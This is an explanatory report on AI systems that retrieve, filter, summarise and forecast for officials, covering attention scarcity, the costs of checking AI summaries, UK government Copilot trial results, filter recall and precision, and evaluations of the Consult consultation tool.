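# AI systems that filter, summarise and forecast for decision-makers in institutions

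## Scarce attention and the work of advisory systems

An AI advisory system is software that retrieves, filters, summarises or forecasts for a person who then makes a decision. Officials use such systems on briefing papers and consultation responses, parliamentary staff use them on amendments, and central bankers use them on economic data. Unlike a traffic camera that issues fines on its own, an advisory system leaves the decision to a person, but it changes the material that person sees when deciding.

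Any institution must find a way to make decisions based on more material than its members can read, without losing the parts they need. For example, a health ministry official may have an hour to decide whether to renew a contract with a private ambulance company. The 50-page file contains the contract, an inspection report, a budget note, two years of complaints and a letter from the paramedics' union. The official needs perhaps 20 minutes to think, call a colleague and write down reasons, which leaves time to read 20 pages at two minutes a page. Someone, or some piece of software, will choose those 20 pages or summarise all 50. If a summary omits the one line of the inspection report that would have changed the decision, the official can't detect the omission by reading carefully, because they have nothing to compare the summary with.

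### What information consumes

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave this problem its classic statement in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (Simon, 1971). Just as a growing population of rabbits makes lettuce scarce, he argued, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He also said that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient (both passages are reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist). The union spent one afternoon on its letter about the ambulance contract, but every official who receives a copy has to spend time reading it.

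Organisations easily overlook that attention is scarce. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The ministry bought line printers with much greater capacity, but apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and other readers could take in more text. The British Foreign Office had earlier reduced its traffic instead. According to Hansard (1953), the record of British parliamentary debates, Anthony Nutting told a fellow member that close control had cut the ministry's telegram traffic by about 50 per cent since 1949, partly by keeping telegrams short.

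Simon drew a design rule from the scarcity of attention. A new processing unit, whether a computer or an office full of people, relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more of what others used to receive than it gives out. In his phrase, it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Suppose that ten officials each read the 50-page file, which takes them 1,000 minutes in all. Reading a two-page summary instead would take the ten of them 40 minutes, saving 960. If five of them still read the original as well, the saving falls to 460. If the same unit also starts a weekly 15-page digest of papers that nobody had read before, the digest takes the officials 300 minutes a week and saves none, because it replaces nothing they used to read. Trials are needed to show whether present AI systems meet Simon's rule once the time spent checking their output is counted.

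Little (2025), in *Information and Attention*, uses Simon's rule to ask project managers what is the least attention a project needs from senior leaders. Simon saw two ways for a system to save attention. It can receive and store material that people would otherwise have to receive, or it can turn its input into output that takes fewer hours to absorb. Either way, a designer should begin by asking how much the system will allow people not to see. The rule is uncomfortable because it means the system helps people by withholding information from them.

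Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed Simon's talk, described attention as a cycle in which a person recognises what deserves notice, keeps track of it, interprets it, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. Because the cycle draws on memory, Deutsch wanted organisations to tolerate some redundancy, so that no single bottleneck could eliminate a relevant fact. Simon's calculation treats a second reader of the same file as a waste, but it leaves out the possibility that the second reader may catch what the first one missed. Deutsch's argument is stronger, at least for decisions where missing one fact could do serious harm. Martin Shubik, an economist who also discussed the talk, showed why sending everybody everything is not a solution. He pointed out that one can swindle an unwary shareholder precisely by supplying financial details and footnotes that the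 shareholder does not understand.

### How organisations steer attention

The essay drew on bounded rationality, a theory Simon had worked on since the 1940s. According to his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), the classical economic model of choice requires people to know all the alternatives, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how they value those consequences now and later, and compare them on one consistent scale. People can't fully do any of this. They have to search for alternatives, and they stop at the first one that meets their level of aspiration, which Simon called satisficing.

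When a decision-maker satisfices, the order of the options can change the choice. Suppose that four companies have bid for the ambulance contract, that the official will accept any bid worth at least 70 points, and that the bids in the file are worth 58, 74, 91 and 66, in that order. The official reads down the list and stops at 74. If the order were reversed, the same official would stop at 91. Someone with time to study all four would choose 91 in either case. When attention is short, the person or system that ranks the items therefore influences the result, even without recommending any of them.

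The economist George Stigler answered this by including search in the classical model, in which a rational person keeps looking until another hour of search costs more than it is expected to yield. Simon had shown the same formal equivalence in 1956, but thought the calculation was too demanding. To apply Stigler's rule, the official would have to estimate the value of the 30 unread pages before reading them, in a case already too complex to work out in full. An advisory system might supply that estimate, but the official would then be relying on a judgement that could be confirmed only by reading the pages.

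Attention is also selective, and extra time does not fix this. In the mid-1930s Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on their aims but quarrelled over money, because one saw a playground as a green space that needed upkeep and the other saw it as a place where children played under guidance. Simon and a colleague later gave executives the same written case about a company and asked for its main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives mostly saw a problem of internal organisation. Limits on attention are not always harmful, however. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, reviews models in which people who attend to only a few features of their surroundings learn faster than people who attend to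 everything, although it adds that nobody has settled whether this carries over to organisations.

If individuals notice so little, an organisation's structure largely determines what its members notice between them. William Ocasio, an American management scholar, built a theory on this idea in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). He defines attention as the noticing, encoding, interpreting and focusing of time and effort by decision-makers on issues (problems, opportunities and threats) and answers (the available proposals, routines and procedures). He argues that what decision-makers do depends on the issues and answers they focus on, and that their focus depends on the situation they are in. The situation, in his account, depends on how the organisation's rules, resources and relationships send particular issues, answers and people into particular meetings, reports and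 procedures, which he calls the firm's channels.

The complaints about the ambulance company might reach the health ministry official as a line in a monthly report, for a sixty-minute meeting with twelve items. Each item then normally gets five minutes, whether it concerns dying patients or the car park. If the complaints move to the top of the agenda, or the meeting is held at an ambulance station, the same people will notice different things. Ocasio gives the example of a committee that meets in a factory and finds production problems harder to overlook.

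The evidence for the theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. Ocasio supports the claim that situations steer attention with field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators, who found that people litter less in clean surroundings, and less still where a single piece of litter draws their attention to the norm. Findings from a parking garage may not carry over to a cabinet committee. Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, call the view influential in research on strategy, but Jonaityte and Warglien report that laboratory tests of organisational attention remain rare. The theory is best used as a guide to where to look. In its terms, an AI advisory system is a new channel, and the settings that rank and shorten its material are among the rules that steer what people notice, along with the agenda and the reporting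 line.

### Four functions

Advisory systems do four kinds of work, all of which are older than computers. This report calls the material they work from (transcripts, submissions, reports and correspondence) "the record".

Retrieval means finding the documents or passages in a collection that bear on a question. The official asks how much notice the ministry must give the ambulance company, and the system returns the relevant clause of the contract. This used to be the job of a registry clerk, who kept the numbered files and knew which cabinet held the contract.

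Filtering determines which items reach the decision-maker and in what order. For example, an official might see six of the two hundred messages about ambulances that arrive in a week. Private secretaries used to do this work, opening the minister's post and choosing what went into the evening's box of papers. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a modern version in the Italian Senate, where a system groups similar amendments, spots overlaps and flags possible filibustering attempts so that staff can compare the substance faster.

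A summarising system gives decision-makers one page to read in place of fifty, as analysts did when they wrote the briefs. The British government used a tool named Consult on more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry. By the government's account, reported in Stokel-Walker's article, the tool sorted them into themes in around two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

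Forecasting estimates how likely an event is, or what value a quantity will take. To predict whether a company's ambulances will arrive within the target time next winter, a staff economist would have drawn a line through past figures and adjusted it by judgement, whereas a system may give a probability of 0.7. According to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), the Bank of England already uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions.

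The functions of these systems overlap in practice. Every summary also filters, since it leaves out most of the record, and a search that returns ten passages filters out all the others. With enough time, a person can check a passage, a selection or a summary against the record. A forecast, however, adds a claim that the record does not contain, so until the outcome is known, an official can examine only the reasoning behind it and the forecaster's past results.

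### How a language model with retrieval produces an answer

Much of this work now uses large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to text. An LLM on its own has no access to a ministry's files, so engineers connect it to a search system. This arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, works in four stages.

Software first builds an index. It cuts the documents into passages of, say, 300 words. It then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A 50-page file with 500 words a page yields about 83 passages.

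Then comes the search. The software turns the official's question into a vector too and compares it with every passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the vectors of three passages are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries: 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the first passage, 0.8 for the second and 0.6 for the third. A system that keeps two passages drops the third. Many systems add a keyword search, which handles names and file numbers better, and some let the LLM run further searches when the first results seem inadequate.

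The software then puts the chosen passages in the prompt, the text that the LLM receives, along with the question and an instruction such as "answer only from these passages and cite them". Eight passages of 300 words make 2,400 words, about a tenth of the 50-page ambulance file. Current models can take in the whole file at once, so an institution can skip the search when it has only one such file. An archive of 100,000 pages is too long for that, and the eight passages would give the LLM only about five pages of it.

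Finally, the LLM generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the prompt contains the notice clause, "six" may have a probability of 0.95 after "the notice period is", and "three" 0.03.

This design can produce two kinds of error. If the search misses the decisive passage, the LLM writes without it, and the answer may read just as smoothly. Even when the right passage is in the prompt, the LLM can still write "three", because the basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the contract. Designers can add a check, by software or by a person, but somebody has to build and pay for it.

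### Advice inside an institution

A person at home who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs can ignore the reply, and mostly bears the consequences alone. The health official, by contrast, works in an institution. Ministries, courts, regulators, armies and firms give their members mandates that limit what they may decide and on what grounds. They also have procedures, such as a duty to consult the union before a contract lapses. This morning's summary may stay on file for years and serve as the next official's starting point. The official's superiors will probably read only the summary, and auditors, courts or parliament can review the decision. The decision also affects patients waiting for the ambulance, who never see the page the official relied on and cannot correct it.

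Each of these features can stop an error or spread it. A superior may spot a figure that looks wrong, or may pass it on with added authority. Review depends on a record of what was done, so the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, in Stokel-Walker's article, asks for systems that let an institution establish "who did what, when". In the same article, Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that a judge can strike down a regulation if officials don't properly follow the required steps, whether or not they used AI. Someone using a chatbot alone doesn't face this legal risk, but also lacks the protection that such procedures provide.

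Government use of AI was common by 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, 43 per cent of public-sector employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at least a few times a year, up from 28 per cent in the spring of 2024; Semafor's *More employees using AI, survey finds* (2026) puts frequent users at 21 per cent. In a survey by an Irish union of senior civil servants, almost half said that they used AI at work at least weekly and just over a quarter said daily, as The Irish Times reported in *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026). Forty-nine per cent said that their workplace lacked sufficiently clear guidelines. Only about half of the union's 4,500 members took part. If none of the others used AI, the weekly share would be nearer a quarter, which would still include many people close to ministers. Some governments run their own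 AI services. Japan's Digital Agency surveyed officials in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the state's generative AI service, and received 6,439 replies. Of those who used it at least weekly, 71.7 per cent were satisfied, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026).

These figures count every use of AI, including polishing emails, so they overstate how much it shapes the advice that decision-makers receive. The evidence on its use in advice is mostly anecdotal. Dunn, who spoke to dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and members of parliament, most of them anonymously, writes that AI summarises briefings for British ministers and that the government used it to analyse departments' bids for money in the Spending Review of June 2025. In the United States, the Pentagon has opened a platform with Google's Gemini models to more than three million civilian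 and military users. *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) lists summarising policy guidance among the platform's everyday tasks.

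## Does an advisory system save attention?

The usual case for an advisory system is that it gives decision-makers time, and that time improves their decisions. This argument has four premises:

1. Attention is what limits the decision.
2. The system's output takes less time to read and check than the record.
3. The volume of incoming material does not grow in response.
4. People use the freed time to judge better.

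The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. If the official with the ambulance file saves 40 minutes but then receives four times as many files, or spends that time in another meeting, the patients gain nothing.

### Unread and unwelcome facts

Institutions sometimes make poor decisions because nobody read the relevant material. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes an April 2022 directive from the British Ministry of Justice telling prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Researchers had studied such labels for 60 years and found that negative ones make other people more likely to expect reoffending. Gilbert, who has worked in government, presumes that the people behind the directive had not read this research. A system that found and summarised it might have helped them, although she knows of no study showing that the word "resident" itself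 reduces reoffending.

Her other example is harder to blame on a lack of attention. In 2014 the same ministry launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid the companies by results. Reoffending data take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a single company, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not properly measure. Probation staff objected, and in 2016 the Public Accounts Committee, the members of parliament who scrutinise government spending, warned that the payment model could not work. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

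The ministry had heard the objections to that reform, so a better summary of them would probably have changed little. Gilbert herself writes that a minister's view sometimes rests on a misunderstanding that nobody present has the standing or incentive to correct. Some decisions go wrong because decision-makers have too little attention, and others because the decisive fact is unwelcome. Before buying a system, an institution could check which of these caused its last ten bad decisions.

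### The arithmetic of checking

For decisions that do suffer from a lack of reading time, a short formula gives the saving:

saving per item = r − s − vc

Here r is the time needed to read the record, s is the time needed to read the summary, v is the share of items the official checks against the record, and c is the time each check takes.

In an invented example, an official takes 60 minutes to read a record and 5 minutes to read its summary. The official reads every summary and checks one in five by reading the full record. Each item then takes 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 minutes on average, which saves 43 minutes. The official can handle about 3.5 times as many items in the same hours (60 / 17). If the volume grows that much, the official spends as much time on the work as before.

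The formula does not distinguish wrong summaries from right ones, so it needs another term for undetected errors. Suppose that 5 per cent of summaries contain an error that leads to a wrong decision, that each wrong decision takes 600 minutes to correct, and that a check always finds the error. An unchecked summary adds an average of 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes of later work. The table shows the result in minutes per item for different amounts of checking.

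| Share of items checked | Time saved | Expected cost of undetected errors | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| One in five | 43 | 24 | 19 |
| Half | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| All | −5 | 0 | −5 |

An official who checks every summary spends five minutes more per item than one who never had a summary. When checking a summary takes as long as reading the record, an institution can save time only by leaving some summaries unchecked. If a wrong decision takes 1,800 minutes to repair, however, an unchecked summary saves 55 minutes but adds an average of 90 minutes of repairs. Checking every summary still adds five minutes per item, so the official does better to read the file without a summary.

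Institutions can improve this result in two ways. The first is to check the items most likely to contain errors. If the official can identify the riskiest fifth of items, and those contain four-fifths of the errors, the expected time lost to undetected errors falls from 24 minutes to 6 and the net saving rises to 37. The second is to make checks faster, for example by linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage. If following the links takes ten minutes, the official can check every item and still save 45 minutes. However, links only help the official check what the summary contains. To find out whether it left out a line of the inspection report, someone has to read the report, so the check takes an hour again.

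People who read the whole record also miss things, so the harm from a summary's errors should be measured against the harm from the errors the reader would have made. If a tired official on page 45 overlooks more than the system does, the unchecked summary may be the better choice even when the stakes are high.

### What the British trials found

The British government's best-known figure for time saved comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds language models to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and retrieves information from the user's own documents. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) covers 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations who had licences from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Near the end, a survey asked them how much time Copilot saved them per day, with answers from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than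 an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

Only 7,115 people answered, about 36 per cent of those with a licence. If all the others had saved nothing, the average would be about nine minutes. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but some of the others certainly saved nothing, because around a fifth of licence holders were not using Copilot in a given month. Much of the reported saving also had little to do with reading. The largest saving, 24 minutes, came from drafting documents. Policy teams, whose work is closest to advising a minister, found that Copilot handled nuance poorly, as it did sources that contained conflicting opinions. Staff who tried Copilot's agents on a folder of documents had difficulty getting them to identify exactly which documents an answer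 came from, which makes checking slower.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, studied its own staff more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to a random sample. In November 2024 it asked all the licence holders to keep a diary for a week, noting each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. Three hundred returned usable diaries. When calculating the time saved, the analysts counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use the output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

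The correction shrank most of the savings. The average saving fell from 1.6 to 0.8 hours per task for summarising research, from 1.2 to 0.7 for transcribing or summarising meetings, and from 0.6 to 0.2 for summarising emails. After the correction, scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot than without it.

The department also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised reports in 12 minutes 37 seconds on average, against 41 minutes 34 seconds, and scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy, against 2.5. This is the best evidence on summarising from any of the British trials, because somebody timed and marked the work. In data analysis the Copilot users were slower (25 minutes against 20.5) and less accurate (1.5 against 2.7). With so few people spread over four tasks, one unusually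 good or bad participant could have produced either result.

The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day after adjusting for job, grade, demographics and keenness on AI. This estimate is better than the 26-minute one, but it again relies on what staff reported rather than on measured time. Managers and colleagues had often nominated the people who received licences, and nobody had measured how long tasks took beforehand.

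The gains look smaller among civil servants in general. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that 27 per cent of respondents to the Civil Service People Survey of autumn 2025 said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The survey drew 343,961 responses, according to *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026). Saving twenty-six minutes a day would add up to more than two hours a week. However, the survey included people without a Copilot licence, so it measures how far the benefit has spread more than what the tool can do.

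Ministers treated the 26-minute saving as established. In a written answer to parliament, a technology minister stated that a pilot found that such tools "save an average of 26 minutes per person per day" (Narayan, *Public Sector*, 2025). In March 2026 Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office to ask how this "curiously specific" figure had been calculated (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). He presumed that the data were self-reported and might not represent the time actually saved. He also asked whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and new staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) replied on 23 March.

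The question about costs is harder to settle. The government has said that its financial systems do not allow it to publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026).

### Why reported and measured savings differ

The diary and observed-task results differ most for data analysis. Diarists reported saving two hours per task, or 0.6 hours after the correction, while the people observed took longer with Copilot and did worse. Small samples may explain part of the gap, but there are good reasons to expect self-reported savings to be too high.

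People who record in a diary how much time Copilot saved them have to guess how long the task would have taken without it, because nobody timed that version. They may overestimate the saving because a draft that appears in ten seconds is easier to remember than the 15 minutes spent correcting it, which feel like ordinary work. They may also base their guess on the hardest version of the task, even though they would have done a shorter version by hand.

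The people who respond may not be typical users. Volunteers made up about 70 per cent of licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade but 82 per cent of its diarists. In the cross-government survey, 39 per cent of respondents said that they used Copilot several times a day. Microsoft's usage data for the Department for Business and Trade show that only about 30 per cent of licence holders used it on an average working day, with 1.14 actions per person. At that rate, each action would have to save 23 minutes for the total to reach 26 minutes a day. Other departments may have used Copilot more, but the most likely explanation is that keen users answered the survey.

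Respondents may also have wanted to keep the tool. The Department for Work and Pensions ran its survey in late February 2025, when licences were due to end in March, and 77 per cent of users said they were extremely interested in an extension. The department also warns more generally of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a survey's statements whatever one thinks.

Counting "more than an hour" as exactly 60 minutes understates the savings of the heaviest users, so the biases don't all run in the same direction. Even accurate timing would miss cases where one person saves time by taking up someone else's. Suppose an official uses Copilot to draft a ten-page briefing in one hour, but without it would have spent two hours writing four pages. At two minutes a page, six colleagues each spend 12 extra minutes reading the longer version. The official saves 60 minutes, but the colleagues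 lose 72 in total, which a survey of Copilot users would miss.

### When the volume grows

Easier drafting therefore adds to the reading that an advisory system is meant to reduce, even within one office. The diaries give some evidence of this growth. The saving on research summaries fell from 1.6 hours to 1.4 after allowing for outputs that nobody used, and to 0.8 after also allowing for work that people took on only because they had Copilot.

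Growth from outside could be much larger. Writing an objection to a housing scheme used to take an evening, and the effort kept the numbers down. An objector can now produce one in a few minutes, but the planning officer still needs as long to read it. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that people in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. Stokel-Walker compares the danger to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker disables a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. A foreign state could try to skew a consultation in the same way. The threat is plausible, but his article gives no figures for how much submissions have grown.

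In the earlier invented example, reading a hundred submissions at 60 minutes each takes 6,000 minutes. With the system it takes 1,700. If submissions then become easier to write and their number rises to 500 as a result, the office needs 8,500 minutes even with the system, more than the 6,000 it needed before.

In practice the office probably won't get those extra hours, so it will read the summaries and check fewer of them. If it has 6,000 minutes for 500 submissions, it can check only about one summary in nine instead of one in five. It can check one in sixty if there are 1,000 submissions, and none if there are 1,200. The office seems from the outside to be coping because it meets its deadlines with the same staff, but more errors get through.

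Schmitz proposes to stop the flooding by getting "every citizen to say one thing". This would cap the number of submissions, but the ministry would have to know who each citizen is. A nurse who wants to report unsafe ambulances without her employer finding out might stay silent, as might people who lack identity documents or distrust the state. A limit of one submission also suits someone with a simple opinion better than someone with three separate pieces of evidence, and officials would need a rule for charities and unions that speak for thousands of members.

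An institution can instead group similar submissions and read one from each group, as the Italian Senate's system does with amendments. Reading time then depends on the number of different points, which may hardly grow as more submissions arrive. Five thousand objections to a housing scheme might contain 30 distinct arguments. This suits consultations, whose purpose is to find out what officials have overlooked, and it is why the British government could use its Consult tool on tens of thousands of responses. But grouping can put an unusual submission in a large group of more typical ones, where it may go unread. It also doesn't show whether an argument came from 5,000 people or from one person with a script, which matters to a minister who cares how strongly the public feels.

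Charging a fee or requiring a long form would restore some of the effort that submissions used to take, but the burden would fall mostly on people with little money or time. The old effort also kept out some good submissions. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse civil servants were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues were, and staff whose first language isn't English told interviewers that it helped them communicate. A resident who could never have written a planning objection may benefit as much. Some of the additional submissions would then come from people whom institutions should have heard from all along.

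### Where the freed time goes

Even if the extra volume does not use up the time saved, people may not spend that time improving their judgements. The Government Digital Service could not identify how users spent it, although more than 70 per cent agreed that Copilot cut routine work and left more time for strategic activities. At the Department for Business and Trade, some interviewees said they moved to higher-value work, while others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed users becoming more productive. The evaluators found no robust evidence of a productivity gain, but they had collected little data on this because measuring productivity was not one of their main aims.

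An advisory system may not free an official's attention, because the official often doesn't control the time it saves. If a summary tool halves the work on each case, a manager can double the caseload, or a finance ministry can cut the staff. *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*, from the FDA, a British civil servants' union, describes a report by the union and the Fabian Society, a think tank. The report proposes that departments keep and reinvest the savings from AI instead of automatically returning them. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* says that research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body, found significant differences in how long professionals spent checking AI transcripts and in how any time saved might return to the profession.

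Probation officers use a tool named Justice Transcribe to write up their meetings with people on probation. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* reports a government estimate that the tool will save about 450,000 hours a year. Like the 23 minutes per case that the Home Office reported for its asylum summary tool, this is the government's own figure. But staff also said that their notes improved and that they engaged better with the person they were meeting, because they no longer had to write while listening. Officers gain this attention during the meeting itself, so the benefit doesn't depend on what managers later do with the hours saved.

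The strongest reason to expect better policy from advisory systems is that they can give evidence to officials who would otherwise have read none. The formula assumes that without a summary the official would have read the record for an hour, but often the official would have read nothing. Gilbert has more than once watched four men in a Downing Street room settle a policy overnight for announcement the next morning. In such cases, a five-minute summary of the research takes five minutes to read and saves no time, yet it may be the only evidence they see. The Department for Business and Trade's correction counts such a summary as a loss because nobody would have done the task without Copilot, even though it could be the most useful thing the tool produced that week.

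The same reasoning applies to early warnings. Gilbert's deeper complaint about Transforming Rehabilitation is that there was no point when someone could say it was going wrong and intervene. No official can read every inspection report and complaint from 21 companies each week, but a system can, and it costs little to run. An imperfect system can still be better than nobody reading them. Language models have also improved a great deal since the trials of late 2024, so the error rates from those trials probably overstate today's.

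Most of the objections to the 26 minutes don't apply to this argument, because the promised benefit is better-informed decisions rather than shorter days. But the argument holds only if the summary includes the fact that matters and people will act on that fact even when it is unwelcome. A survey of time saved can't test either condition. A better trial would give two groups of officials the same file and an hour to read it, with only one group using the system, and count how many in each group notice the line in the inspection report that should change the decision.

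## Filtering: what the decision-maker never sees

Filtering determines what reaches the decision-maker and in what order. An official cannot notice the decisive line in an inspection report that never arrives. The filter, whether a private secretary or software, gives each item a score or a label, then applies a rule about what happens to it. Either step can fail. If an office files all complaints unread, a clerk can correctly label a letter "complaint" and the official will still never see it.

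Different kinds of filter hide different things. A search scores items against a query, so an official who types "late ambulances" will not find the letter about crews driving without sleep. Ranking removes nothing, but a reader who stops at item 20 will not see item 300. Sorting into themes shows the decision-maker the names and sizes of groups of items. For example, the OECD's *Policy evaluation* describes how Norway's audit office used machine learning to classify more than 300,000 police cases. Triage gives each item a level of urgency or risk, which determines who deals with it and how soon. A complaint in the lowest class is delayed, and may never be dealt with if the queue never clears.

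### Recall, precision and rarity

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of important items that it passes on, and precision is the share of passed items that are important. Somebody has to decide what "important" means before either can be calculated, and that decision is a question of values as much as of technique.

Suppose ambulance crews send the health ministry 10,000 incident reports a year, and 100 of the reports describe a fault that could kill a patient. The ministry's filter has a recall of 95 per cent and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other 9,900 reports. It passes 95 important reports and 495 unimportant ones, 590 in all, so its precision is 95 / 590, or 16 per cent. It drops 9,410 reports, of which 5 are important.

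Five out of six reports that reach the official are false alarms, even though the filter is right 95 per cent of the time, because important reports are rare. The filter wrongly passes only a small share of the unimportant reports, but there are so many of them that these errors outnumber the important reports it passes. The table shows how the same filter performs on 10,000 reports as the number of important ones varies. Its last column gives the number of discarded reports a reviewer would have to pick at random and read for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one important report.

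| Important reports | Reports passed | Precision | Important reports dropped | Discarded reports to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% | 50 of 8,600 | about 500 |
| 100 | 590 | 16% | 5 of 9,410 | about 4,240 |
| 20 | 518 | 4% | 1 of 9,482 | about 9,010 |

The figure of 4,240 comes from the chance of missing all five important reports. A reviewer who reads n of the 9,410 discarded reports misses any given important one with probability 1 − n/9,410, and all five with a probability of about (1 − n/9,410)⁵. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 4,240, which is seven times as many reports as the filter passed and takes 141 hours to read at two minutes each. False alarms are easier to find because they are among the reports the official receives. Reading two of those gives a 97 per cent chance of finding one.

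The ministry may learn very little from a smaller audit. Suppose recall is really 80 per cent, so the filter drops 20 important reports instead of 5. A reviewer who reads 500 discarded reports has about a one-in-three chance of finding no important ones, and may then conclude that the filter works well. A filter's omissions are therefore far harder to audit than its false alarms, especially when important items are rare.

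This difference also affects how an institution adjusts its filter. Most filters have a threshold, a score above which an item passes. The official sees 495 false alarms a year and complains about them, so the engineers raise the threshold. The filter might then pass 80 important reports and 120 others. The official is pleased to have a third as much to read, but 15 more reports of potentially fatal faults go unread, and nobody complains about those until a patient dies.

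### How Consult sorts a consultation

Consult, the tool behind the British government's review of the water industry, has an unusually full public record. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the government, built it and has published its code and several evaluations. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe how it worked on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures:

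1. Software goes through all the answers to a question and proposes a long list of themes. It condenses these into a short list, with example answers for each theme.
2. Policy experts read both lists and the examples. They merge, split, add or rename themes, an engineer updates the list, and they repeat the process until everyone agrees. The Scottish officials split a theme covering "all protected characteristics" into one theme for each characteristic.
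3. An LLM assigns each answer to one or more of the agreed themes.
4. Reviewers see one answer at a time next to its themes, change any they disagree with and save the result. Officials can then see how often each theme came up.

People spent most of their effort on the list of themes. The Scottish officials found it demanding to agree on a list, and later rounds were as hard as the first. Checking the themes assigned to each answer was quick, taking a median of 23 seconds. Together, six reviewers checked every answer, but they said they would rather check only some once they trusted the tool more.

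To measure agreement, the evaluators treated the reviewer's final choice of themes as correct and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns an answer to "late ambulances" and "staff shortages" but Consult assigns it only to "late ambulances", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators calculated F1 for each answer and averaged the scores. They did the same for pairs of human reviewers, because two people often disagree about what an answer means.

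In the largest test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions. The scores for the water review come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers with each other |
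|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier trial) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes from the benefits consultation that Consult agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. This comparison is biased in Consult's favour because both reviewers started from its choice of themes and edited it. Two people who edit the same draft will usually differ from each other more than either differs from the draft. If each reviewer independently leaves 80 per cent of Consult's choices alone, each agrees with Consult 80 per cent of the time, but both leave the same choice alone only 64 per cent of the time.

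The evaluators also took the two scores from different phases of the trial, the human score from the first and Consult's from the second, after experts had given more feedback on the themes. The choice of phase can make a large difference. On a separate batch of answers from a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with each other. In the second phase it scored about 0.86.

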